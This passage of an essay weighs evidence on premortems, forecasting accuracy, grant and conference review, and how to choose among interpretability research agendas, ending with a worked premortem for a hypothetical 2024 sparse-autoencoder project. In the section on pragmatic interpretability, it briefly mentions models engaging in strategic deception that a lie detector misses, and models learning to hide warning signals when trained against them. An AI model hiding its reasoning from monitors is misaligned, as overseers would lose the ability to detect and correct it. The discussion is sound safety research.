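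Later papers have repeated Klein's version, and some go beyond it. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) recommends premortems, saying they can improve people's ability to identify reasons by 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* (2026) cites a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, turning what was originally a count of reasons into a claim about forecasting.

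Suppose a team thinks of ten possible causes of failure in an ordinary discussion and thirteen in a premortem. The three extra causes help only if at least one is a real danger that the team would otherwise have missed. If all three are far-fetched, the team has more to worry about but no better idea of what will happen.

### Experiments on confidence

Researchers have since tested premortems on several tasks, but they have measured different things:

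| Task | Participants | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown | 178 students | Confidence in the plan |
| Judging a plan for a university security breach | 53 and 43 students | Confidence in the plan and understanding of it |
| Predicting sports results, meeting health goals and solving anagrams | 2,345 people | Confidence, types of reasons and action taken |
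| Finding risks in a plan to give a torpedo a new fuse | 101 programme managers and engineers | Quality of risks and of changes to the plan |
| Six field challenges | 48 cadets | Quality of plans, fixation and errors |
| Judging an engineering plan and a complex, unfamiliar plan | 72 and 82 people | Number and types of reasons and solutions |

None of these experiments reported whether premortems made forecasts more accurate, and none involved a research project.

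To show that premortems reduce overconfidence, supporters most often cite the flu experiment. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) divided the students among five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either list. The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative because both groups looked only for problems, so the extra drop seems to come from treating the failure as certain.

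The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. This group had earlier lost the most confidence, so it had the most to regain. The larger rise would be reasonable if its solutions had improved the plan the most, but nobody carried out the plan to see whether it worked.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence. They asked 53 students to imagine that their university had emailed them about a possible security breach and given them five days to change their passwords. One group imagined that the plan for dealing with the breach had failed completely (the premortem), another imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell about 0.8 standard deviations more in the premortem group than in the other two.

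In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues expected group premortems to lower confidence more than individual ones, but found no significant difference. With so few students, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either format. They also conclude that the procedure improved idea generation, but they report results only for confidence and understanding.

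The largest set of studies is *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021). Participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy-football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined doing badly and gave at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified result or did no exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. As a side effect, a larger share of the reasons people gave concerned things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather.

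Forecasters can't control sports results, so blaming luck for a bad basketball prediction may be accurate. Luck is a less convincing explanation for a missed health goal. Klein's article gives similar examples from business. One executive blamed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar sustainability project on the chief executive's retirement, and another blamed a government agency that had revised its policies. A team can prepare for such events, but if they fill its list of reasons for failure, the team may overlook faults in its own work.

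Gandhi and colleagues also gave participants a chance to act on their reasons, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction. People who had done a premortem were no more likely to do so. But they were working alone, with no project manager to turn their reasons into a new plan. The sports predictions all had definite outcomes, so the researchers could have scored them, but their summary doesn't report accuracy.

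### Experiments on risks and plans

The best evidence that premortems help people find risks comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff. They were interested in black swans. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation behind the experiment, describes these as risks that are unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic.

According to Collins, the researchers assigned experienced programme managers and engineers at random to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. Every team had 45 minutes to examine a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk had to score above 70 on both scales to count as high quality.

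The premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks than the brainstorming teams and suggested more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed serious risks, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying those. Of all the experiments, this one came closest to checking people's reasons against what really happened.

But 101 people in teams of four to six make only about 17 to 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same historical case. As with Finley's tornado warnings, a forecaster needs to know how many false alarms a team raises as well as how many real dangers it identifies, and a longer list will usually contain more of both.

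EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of use at Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. The reviewers thought the technique was much better at bringing out risks. Their review covered real projects, which is an advantage over student exercises, but it was not a randomised trial, and an organisation that has used a method for that long may be biased in its favour.

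A short premortem also helped teams that had to carry out their own plans. *Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment with 48 cadets (52 in a later account) from an officer-training programme at Michigan Technological University. Small teams attempted six field challenges, using the premortem for half and their usual way of checking plans for the rest. With the premortem, they planned better, made fewer errors, got stuck on one approach less often and took no longer overall. This suggests that premortems can improve a team's performance as well as lower its confidence. However, the challenges were short and practical, and cadets can see that a plan has failed much sooner than a research team can.

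Researchers at the same university also compared premortems with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people who evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons and solutions people gave. Among 82 people who judged a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different types of reasons. Part of the benefit of a premortem may come from thinking seriously about failure in any form. If so, brainstorming or a team's usual routine would be easy for a premortem to outperform.

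Most of these experiments could not test whether a premortem makes it safe to disagree. The students who judged a lockdown plan, for example, had no manager to offend and were not risking their careers. A group whose members already criticise one another freely might gain less from a premortem than Klein's business teams did, but nobody has tested this.

It is also uncertain whether people can name in advance the issues that will matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a related problem. The models first named the questions on which they expected forecasts of an event to disagree, and one of the prompts used a premortem. The researchers then collected many separate forecasts of the same event and identified the factual questions on which those forecasts disagreed. Across 59 basketball games and 15 questions about current events,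 the two lists overlapped less than they would have if their items had been randomly shuffled between them.

For one game, a model's list included whether free throws would be decisive. The forecasts differed on more specific points, such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. Reber and colleagues did not test people, and they compared the lists with disagreements between forecasts, not with what decided the games. Still, a premortem may also miss specific problems if its entries are general, such as "we ran out of time".

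### Why lower confidence is not better judgement

Researchers who measure confidence usually assume that people start out with too much of it. Whether lowering it helps depends on how often projects succeed. If a share $q$ of similar projects succeed and a team gives each one a probability $p$, the expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. Suppose that premortems lower every forecast from 80% to 65%:

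| Share of projects that succeed | Brier score at 80% | Brier score at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 72.5% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The cut helps if half of projects succeed and hurts if 90% succeed. The break-even point is 72.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

Lead investigators gave their clinical trials an average 60% chance of showing a significant benefit, and 43% of the trials did, so moderately lower forecasts would have been more accurate. In the markets on COVID-19 preprints, the average price implied a 62% chance of replication, and about 65% of claims replicated. A premortem that made those traders less confident would probably have made their forecasts worse.

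Lowering every project's forecast by the same amount also leaves their ranking unchanged, so it can't help anyone choose among them. Suppose a group gives two projects an 80% chance each, and the first later succeeds while the second fails. The average Brier score is 0.34, and lowering both forecasts to 65% improves it to 0.27. But if a premortem exposes a real flaw in the second project, the group might keep the first at 80% and lower the second to 50%. The score is then 0.145, and the group knows which project to prefer. Confidence falls by an average of 15 points in both cases, so readers can't distinguish them if an experiment reports only that average.

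Premortems can also distort comparisons between projects if the group doesn't run the same exercise on each. Suppose a group gives project A a 75% chance of success and project B 70%. It holds a premortem on A alone, and its estimate for A falls to 60%. B now looks better, although the group has learned nothing new about B, and its estimate for A may have fallen only because imagining failure tends to lower confidence.

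A premortem also provides no estimate of how likely failure is, because it starts by assuming it. The probability that a project fails because of some cause $c$ is

$$P(\text{failure from } c)=P(\text{failure})\times P(c\mid\text{failure}),$$

where the last term is the probability that $c$ was the cause if the project failed. A premortem can help a team estimate this term. If the team thinks that half of all failures would come from losing a key member, the chance of failing for that reason is 5% if failure has a probability of 10%, and 30% if it has a probability of 60%. The list of causes could be the same in both cases.

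A forecast is harder to score if the premortem improves the plan. A team might lower its forecast to 50% because of a flaw, fix the flaw and then succeed. Its forecast would score badly even though the warning was useful. The team should make a new forecast after revising the plan and compare that one with the outcome.

A trial could test whether premortems improve forecasters' judgement or only make them more pessimistic. Two groups would forecast the same projects' chances of success, but only one group would do premortems. The researchers would then subtract the same amount from each of the other group's forecasts so that both groups had the same average. If the premortem group still scored better, the premortems would have helped it identify which projects were likely to fail. If not, subtracting a few points from every forecast would have worked equally well and taken less time.

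### Considering the opposite, training and base rates

Premortems resemble an older technique called considering the opposite, in which people list reasons why their first answer might be wrong. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* (2015) treats the premortem as a modified version of this technique. The repliCATS procedure similarly has people give a lowest and a highest probability before a best estimate. Unlike the premortem, considering the opposite has evidence from tests with known answers. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people answering general-knowledge questions were better calibrated when they had written down a reason against the answer they chose.

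*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) reports that Hirt and Markman found similar benefits from considering any alternative outcome, not just the opposite one. A research team could therefore imagine a mixed or puzzling result as well as complete failure. The review found little evidence that the technique improves clinical reasoning. In one study, medical students who presented cases in a new format considered a wider range of diagnoses, but it remains unclear whether such methods make the final diagnosis more accurate. Research on premortems also leaves unclear whether generating more ideas leads to better conclusions.

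Asking for too many reasons may backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list three or twelve thoughts about success or failure, before an exam or just after they learned their grades. The effect of listing thoughts depended on both their content and how easily they came to mind. Someone who struggles to find a twelfth reason for failure may take that as a sign that failure is unlikely. Klein's instruction to write down every possible reason could have this effect on a person working alone, though hearing everyone else's reasons may counteract it.

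There is stronger evidence that training in forecasting improves accuracy than that premortems do. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a course in probability during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. The course took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from comparable past cases. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained ones, which would reduce a score of 0.25 to between 0.22 and 0.24. The improvement is modest, but there is no comparable figure for premortems. The benefit may be smaller for forecasts about research, because the tournament questions were about world politics and had clear answers fairly soon.

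Starting from the base rate can make a much larger difference when people are badly wrong about it. In the survey of clinical trials, the historical rate predicted on-time completion far better than the investigators' own estimates did, but it was no better at predicting scientific results. That comparison doesn't show how much the investigators would have improved if someone had told them the base rates, because people may decide that their own project is an exception.

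Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, recommends a formal version of this approach. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes reference class forecasting, in which planners collect the outcomes of similar past projects and place the new project within that range. Suppose ten earlier projects, each planned for six months, took seven to fifteen months, with a median of nine. A team planning another six-month project should start from nine months and adjust that estimate only if it has evidence that its project differs from the others.

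Flyvbjerg has another reason to rely on past outcomes. He found that forecasts had not become more accurate over decades, as they should have if poor data and models were the main causes of error and planners learned from their mistakes. He attributes much of the error to optimism and to people who deliberately misrepresent a project's prospects. A premortem might correct honest optimism, but it is unlikely to correct deliberate exaggeration, because a leader who inflates a forecast to win funding may already know why the project could fail.

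A base rate also has limits, since it requires comparable projects with known outcomes and can't rank the projects within that group. A premortem may help with ranking if it uncovers a flaw that most of the comparable projects didn't have. But a team that starts from the base rate shouldn't lower its forecast for every reason on the premortem's list, because the base rate already includes past failures caused by problems such as losing key staff or receiving data late.

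## Using researchers' judgment to choose among interpretability agendas

Research leaders have little evidence from which to estimate a base rate for interpretability agendas, because few agendas have finished and nobody has scored a set of forecasts about them. The closest substitutes come from research funders and machine-learning conferences, which judge thousands of whole projects or finished papers.

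### Grant scores and what the grants produced

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sends each grant application to a panel of experts. The application gets a percentile score based on its rank among those the panel reviewed, where 0 is the best. NIH then funds applications roughly in order of score. If panels can predict which projects will do well, grants with better scores should lead to more publications and citations.

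An analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 found that peer review scores did predict citations. Among grants from the same year and field whose applicants had similar records, a score ten points worse went with about 15% fewer citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained less than 1% of the variance in productivity (a correlation of about 0.09). They were barely better than guessing at predicting whether a grant would draw more citations than the median, with an AUC of 0.54. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

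These results are compatible because an effect can be small enough to help little in choosing between two good applications, yet still show up clearly across so many grants. Correlations also shrink when the weaker applications are missing, because the remaining scores differ less. If scores and output were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.09 within the top fifth would correspond to about 0.19 among all applications. Nobody can check this directly because the rejected applicants weren't funded.

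Fang and colleagues suggest that panels could pick the best 20% of applications and then draw lots among them. The Health Research Council of New Zealand had already adopted a lottery for one of its programmes. A leader choosing from a shortlist of respectable agendas is in much the same position as a panel looking only at its top 20%.

### How far reviewers agree

A verdict that depends heavily on who gives it can't be a very accurate forecast. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured this dependence by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports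 that in 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882 (23%). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35% in 2021.

The two committees agreed least about the papers they rated highest. About half of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021 would have been rejected by the other. One committee chose 29 papers for a talk or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. This suggests that researchers may also struggle to pick the single best agenda out of ten.

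Estimates from more recent data are similar. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used a statistical model of public review scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were 20–25%, with no robust trend. They may be slightly low, because the model underestimated the disagreement in the 2021 experiment.

Disagreement between committees limits how accurate either can be. If two committees' scores have a correlation of $\rho$ and their errors are independent, neither committee's scores can correlate above $\sqrt{\rho}$ with any outcome. For the 2021 committees, $\rho$ was 0.59, so the limit is about 0.77. Forecasts within that limit can still be good, but agreement doesn't guarantee that they are. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both favoured papers with long reference lists would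 agree and still be wrong.

Cortes and Lawrence therefore looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), which could easily be chance. Reviewers had also said whether each paper might have a major impact, and those answers correlated slightly better with citations, at 0.16. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

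The shrinkage described above explains part of that contrast. Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies only about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is lower still, but by only about two standard errors, so the evidence that reviewers are especially poor at distinguishing among accepted papers is only suggestive. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

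People were much better at forecasting how noisy the review process would be. Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes predicted 25% disagreement and Lawrence 20%, while the median answer on a public forecasting site was around 30%. Like the lead investigators of clinical trials, authors were bad at forecasting how their own work would do. In 2021 the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 26% of papers were accepted.

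### Funders' forecasts of their own grants

Some funders write down probabilities when they make a grant. Prieto (2022), *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 scored forecasts by staff at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.217, which is better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

The Brier score splits into three parts, which show where these forecasters did well:

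$$\text{Brier score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{resolution}+b(1-b),$$

where $b$ is the base rate, here about a half. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of forecasts, so it reflects discrimination. For Open Philanthropy the calculation is $0.004-0.037+0.250=0.217$. The staff were well calibrated overall, but they had only 0.037 of a possible 0.250 in resolution. That is equivalent to a correlation of $\sqrt{0.037/0.250}\approx 0.38$ with the outcomes.

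The staff did this while spending only seconds or minutes on most forecasts. Their clearest fault was overconfidence, since events they gave a probability above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time. But there were only eight such forecasts, too few to show reliably how overconfident the staff were.

The record probably overstates their forecasting skill in other ways. Staff chose their own questions and usually scored their own answers, and many forecasts that were due had no score yet. Most of Prieto's examples also concern milestones, such as whether a charity would hire staff in two more countries. A person can predict that a laboratory will hire three researchers without knowing whether their idea is good.

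GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar exercise at GiveWell, which funds global health programmes. Of 660 forecasts, 198 had resolved. Staff were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about those they thought unlikely. They were also often too optimistic about timelines, so some questions could not be answered when they fell due. For example, they gave a 60% chance that a water programme would look at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash by April 2023, but by then they had not gathered enough data to redo the estimate.

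Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, but its grantmakers still often forecast the outcomes of their own grants.

### From a replication to an agenda

Prediction market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with replication outcomes. Interpretability agendas differ from replications in several ways, most of which should make forecasts less accurate.

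An agenda takes years, which leaves more time for unforeseen changes. New models and tools may change how well a method works, as happened with single neurons. Prieto found no clear relationship between a forecast's accuracy and its time horizon. But only 13% of the forecasts had horizons of four years or more, and staff may have chosen long-range questions that they found easy.

Success is also less clearly defined. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge. Vague criteria add noise to the outcome, which lowers the accuracy anyone can achieve. But they can inflate measured accuracy if the people who backed an agenda also decide whether it succeeded.

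Forecasters have few comparable cases to consult when they judge an interpretability agenda, whereas for a replication they can consult hundreds of earlier replications and often a p-value. This lack of cases harms calibration most, because nobody knows whether to start from a 5% or a 50% chance of success. It also leaves forecasters with almost no feedback to learn from.

The people who forecast an agenda's success often help determine it, which can make their forecasts more or less accurate. One of Prieto's examples is a forecast of an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew a grant, a decision the forecaster may help make. A leader who believes in an agenda gives it the best staff, which partly explains why it does better. A warning can turn out wrong if it prompts the team to fix the problem and the agenda then succeeds.

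Successful agendas may also be rare but very valuable. If so, a forecaster who expects every agenda to fail will usually be right but will never fund the valuable ones.

An agenda contains many experiments, so some of the luck that can make a single experiment fail averages out, which should make agendas easier to forecast. Even so, forecasts of agendas are probably worse overall than forecasts of replications. The correlation for agendas could be near the 0.2 that grant panels might achieve among all applicants, or lower, but nobody has measured it.

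### What a weak forecast is worth

A weak forecast can still be better than choosing at random, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that the values of $n$ agendas vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that forecasts and values are jointly normal with correlation $r$. An agenda whose forecast is $z$ standard deviations above the average forecast then has an expected value of $\mu+r\sigma z$. If the leader funds the agenda with the highest forecast, $z$ will on average be $e_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. So

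$$E[\text{value of the agenda chosen}]=\mu+r\,\sigma e_n,\qquad E[\text{value of the best agenda}]=\mu+\sigma e_n .$$

The top-ranked agenda's gain over the average agenda is a fraction $r$ of the gain from always picking the best. Bansal and colleagues use this rule to estimate that the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest achieves about 70% of the best idea's gain.

For ten agendas, $e_{10}$ is about 1.54. Suppose that the average agenda is worth 100 units and the standard deviation is 50 (both numbers are invented). Always picking the best agenda would yield 177 units on average. A forecaster with $r=0.6$, about as good as the replication markets, would get 146, and one with $r=0.2$ would get 115. The forecaster with $r=0.2$ would put two randomly chosen agendas in the right order only 56% of the time, compared with 70% for the one with $r=0.6$, but would still beat a random choice by 15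 units. On a budget of many millions, that gain could easily pay for the time it takes to collect the forecasts.

Now suppose the leader can run a cheap pilot test of each agenda, and that pilot results have a correlation of 0.5 with the agendas' eventual values. If the pilot's errors are independent of the forecaster's, the best combination of the two has a correlation $R$ given by

$$R^2=\frac{t_1+t_2}{1+t_1+t_2},\qquad t_i=\frac{r_i^2}{1-r_i^2}.$$

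| How the leader chooses among ten agendas | Forecaster with $r=0.2$ | Forecaster with $r=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 115 | 146 |
| Pilot only | 138 | 138 |
| Forecast and pilot | 140 | 153 |
| Always the best | 177 | 177 |

The pilots add 25 units for the weak forecaster and only 7 for the good one, so in each case they are worth running if all ten together cost less than the gain. Once the pilot results are in, the weak forecaster's opinion adds just two units. A leader who doubts that anyone can foresee which agendas will work should therefore spend more on early tests and less on discussion. But the 0.5 is a guess, and two months of work may reveal little about an agenda that needs five years. In that case, the pilot is no better than the forecast.

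### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that forecasts are equally informative over the whole range, but grant review scores don't seem to be. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, while scores from 3 to 20 did not distinguish productive grants from unproductive ones. A panel that scores this way can recognise the occasional outstanding proposal. If none of the ten agendas is outstanding, the panel's ranking is less informative than one would expect from the overall correlation.

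Very unequal payoffs are a more serious problem. Suppose that one of the ten agendas is worth 1,000 and the others nothing, so the average is still 100. A forecaster's value then depends entirely on the chance of picking the winner, which may not be possible to estimate from a correlation across ordinary projects. Reviewers who rank competent work sensibly could be systematically wrong about strange ideas, and an exceptional result may come from one of those. The NIH data are somewhat reassuring, since better scores predicted papers in the top 0.1% by citations even more strongly than citations in general.

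The model also treats the agendas as independent and the forecasts as comparable. Several interpretability agendas share an assumption, for example that neural networks store concepts as directions in their activations. If that assumption is false, they all lose value, and choosing carefully among them gains less. If each agenda's leader forecasts its success, the highest forecast may simply come from the most optimistic leader, so the same people should forecast every agenda.

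### What to fund

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks researchers should choose problems that matter for safety and find out quickly whether a method helps. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team starts with everything that might help advanced AI go well, then narrows this in steps to what seems essential, what interpretability researchers are especially suited to, and what they can test on current models. Each project has a proxy task, a downstream task on today's models that stands in for a goal on future ones. The team tries the simplest methods first and aims to know within two weeks whether a direction shows promise.

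The best argument for this approach is that it relies little on foresight. Nanda says that most of what a researcher could do is not fruitful, so "you need a thing that helps you fail fast". In the model above, this amounts to replacing a forecast with many quick pilots. The team's experience with SAEs supports the argument, since the team learned far more from tests on practical tasks than from months of improving reconstruction.

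The proxy can stop tracking the goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. The detector would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. The two-week limit may also favour ideas that produce results early. The team concedes that basic science may produce more of the most important insights, and that some of the field should pursue it. But it expects that too many researchers will choose such work anyway because they enjoy it. Its advice is about what an additional researcher should work on, and it lets people continue after two weeks if they make a deliberate decision to.

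Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small, possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger can reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. A fix that nobody understands may also stop working without warning on a new kind of model. Gao's best argument is that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, so knowledge of why a safety method works is more likely to last than the method itself.

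Another argument for reverse-engineering, from Sharkey and colleagues, is that models may use concepts people don't have, and nobody would think to train a probe for those. For instance, a small network learned to do modular addition (the kind used for hours on a clock) with Fourier transforms, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Gao still uses measurement. Researchers can test an explanation of a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, by disabling everything outside it and checking that the behaviour remains. In 2022 a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a somewhat stricter test. The comparison is imperfect, because the team trained new models to be easy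 to interpret instead of explaining existing ones. Gao also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised. Those measures leave a lot of room for progress, but they can't yet help a leader choose between techniques.

One commenter on Gao's essay called full understanding unattainable because no person could comprehend all the detail in a large model, and asked how a less complete version would differ from the pragmatic approach. The commenter still wanted the field to include most of the ambitious agendas. Another thought pragmatic tools had limited potential, because developers who train a model against a warning signal teach it to hide the signal. Any claim that deeper understanding would resist this better is also an untested forecast.

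The dispute depends largely on estimates of small probabilities. Suppose a pragmatic agenda has a 60% chance of producing 2 units of value, for an expected value of 1.2, and an ambitious agenda has a small chance of producing 30. The ambitious agenda has the higher expected value if its chance of success is 5% (1.5), but the lower one if its chance is 3% (0.9). To reliably tell a 3% success rate from a 5% one, a researcher would need more than 600 comparable agendas with known outcomes, and the field has perhaps a dozen. Both camps can therefore keep their views after looking at the same record, and better forecasting won't settle the matter soon.

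This is the best argument for funding several agendas. Suppose the leader choosing among the ten agendas divides the money equally among the three with the highest forecasts instead of giving it all to the first. If returns are proportional to money, the good forecaster's expected gain falls by 14 units and the weak forecaster's by only 5. Spreading the money loses little when forecasts are weak, because the second and third choices are nearly as promising as the first. In return, the leader sees early results from three agendas and can move money towards the best. The first few researchers on an agenda also probably each achieve more than the fiftieth, which favours spreading the money even if the leader learns nothing from the early results.

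Spreading researchers across agendas has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Three groups too small to finish anything would be worse than one that can. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, which is enough for several teams but not for dozens of separate agendas. A single group might reasonably specialise and leave it to funders to support a range of agendas. Another commenter on Gao's essay noted that the whole field benefits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursuing different approaches, as long as both publish.

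On this evidence, a leader can use researchers' judgment to drop the agendas that nearly everyone thinks are weak and to decide which of the rest to test first. The evidence does not justify committing all resources to the top-ranked agenda.

### A premortem for a 2024 SAE project

A hypothetical team plans in January 2024 to spend the year training SAEs on larger models, measuring progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstruct activations. The plan looks good because *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) had described resolving superposition as the foundation for the rest of the field, and the first SAE results had been encouraging.

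Before starting, the members imagine that it is January 2025 and the project has failed. They write down why, and then turn each reason into a question with a definite answer:

| Why the project "failed" | Question for the first eight weeks | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler methods detected things better | Will a classifier that uses at most 20 SAE items have an AUC at least 0.01 higher on text from a new source? | The best of a linear probe, a small fine-tuned model and a prompted model |
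| We could see concepts but not control them | Will switching off SAE items remove a model's knowledge of a chosen subject with less damage to its other abilities? | Fine-tuning the model to forget |
| We found only what we already knew | Among 20 small models with a planted flaw, will auditors who see SAE items find at least five more flaws? | Auditors who read the models' answers and search the training data |
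| Our scores rose but meant nothing | Will single items from a trained SAE detect concepts much better than random directions do? | A random dictionary of the same size |

Each member privately gives a probability for every question, and the team records the average. Someone outside the project runs the baselines, with as much time for tuning as the SAEs get. For the first question, the team picks a detection task hard enough that the best baseline has an AUC below 0.95.

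The answer to the fourth question determines whether the team may keep using its favourite score. The first three questions are about practical uses, and the team bases its stopping rule on them. After eight weeks, it keeps SAEs as its main project only if they win at least two of the three. It may extend the deadline once if it writes down a reason, such as retraining the SAEs on conversations. DeepMind's team similarly advises against more than one extension, and suggests checking in with someone who isn't on the project.

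Any such rule will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that a method worth pursuing would win each test 70% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time, and that the tests are independent. (The figures are invented, and tests that share the same SAEs would not be fully independent.)

| Rule | Abandons a good method | Continues with a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Continue after at least two wins | 22% | 10% |
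| Continue after at least one win | 3% | 49% |

If good and poor methods are equally common, the lenient rule is better when abandoning a good method is more than about twice as bad as continuing with a poor one. Someone who shares Gao's view of the benefits would choose the lenient rule, and someone who thinks time is short might choose the strict one. The team should debate this choice in January, before anyone has results to defend.

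A careful team could have listed all four reasons in the table at the time, without the hindsight available in 2026. Linear probes were already standard tools, and the 2018 tests of saliency maps had shown why a method needs comparing with a random version of itself. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion held after the first SAE results, one participant said that current work was far from useful and failed to explain much of models' performance, though they considered the SAE results good news overall.

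A list of risks written in advance would have been longer than one selected with hindsight, and it would have contained false alarms. Many people would surely have predicted that SAEs would break down on large models, since Olah had named scalability as a major challenge. But according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, nothing broke when researchers scaled SAEs to frontier models. A team that treated this as its main risk could have spent the eight weeks on the wrong test. The requirement for a task with an AUC below 0.95 also comes from hindsight, because linear probes did better than DeepMind's researchers had expected.

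The team also could not have predicted the test results from the premortem. DeepMind's researchers expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, and a team in January 2024 might well have given the first question a 65% chance of "yes". Judging by later studies, SAEs would probably have lost the first two tests and could have won or lost the third. The team would then have ended the main project in March 2024 under the strict rule, but under the lenient rule it might have continued the project as a search for unexpected concepts, the use of SAEs that DeepMind's team still finds promising.
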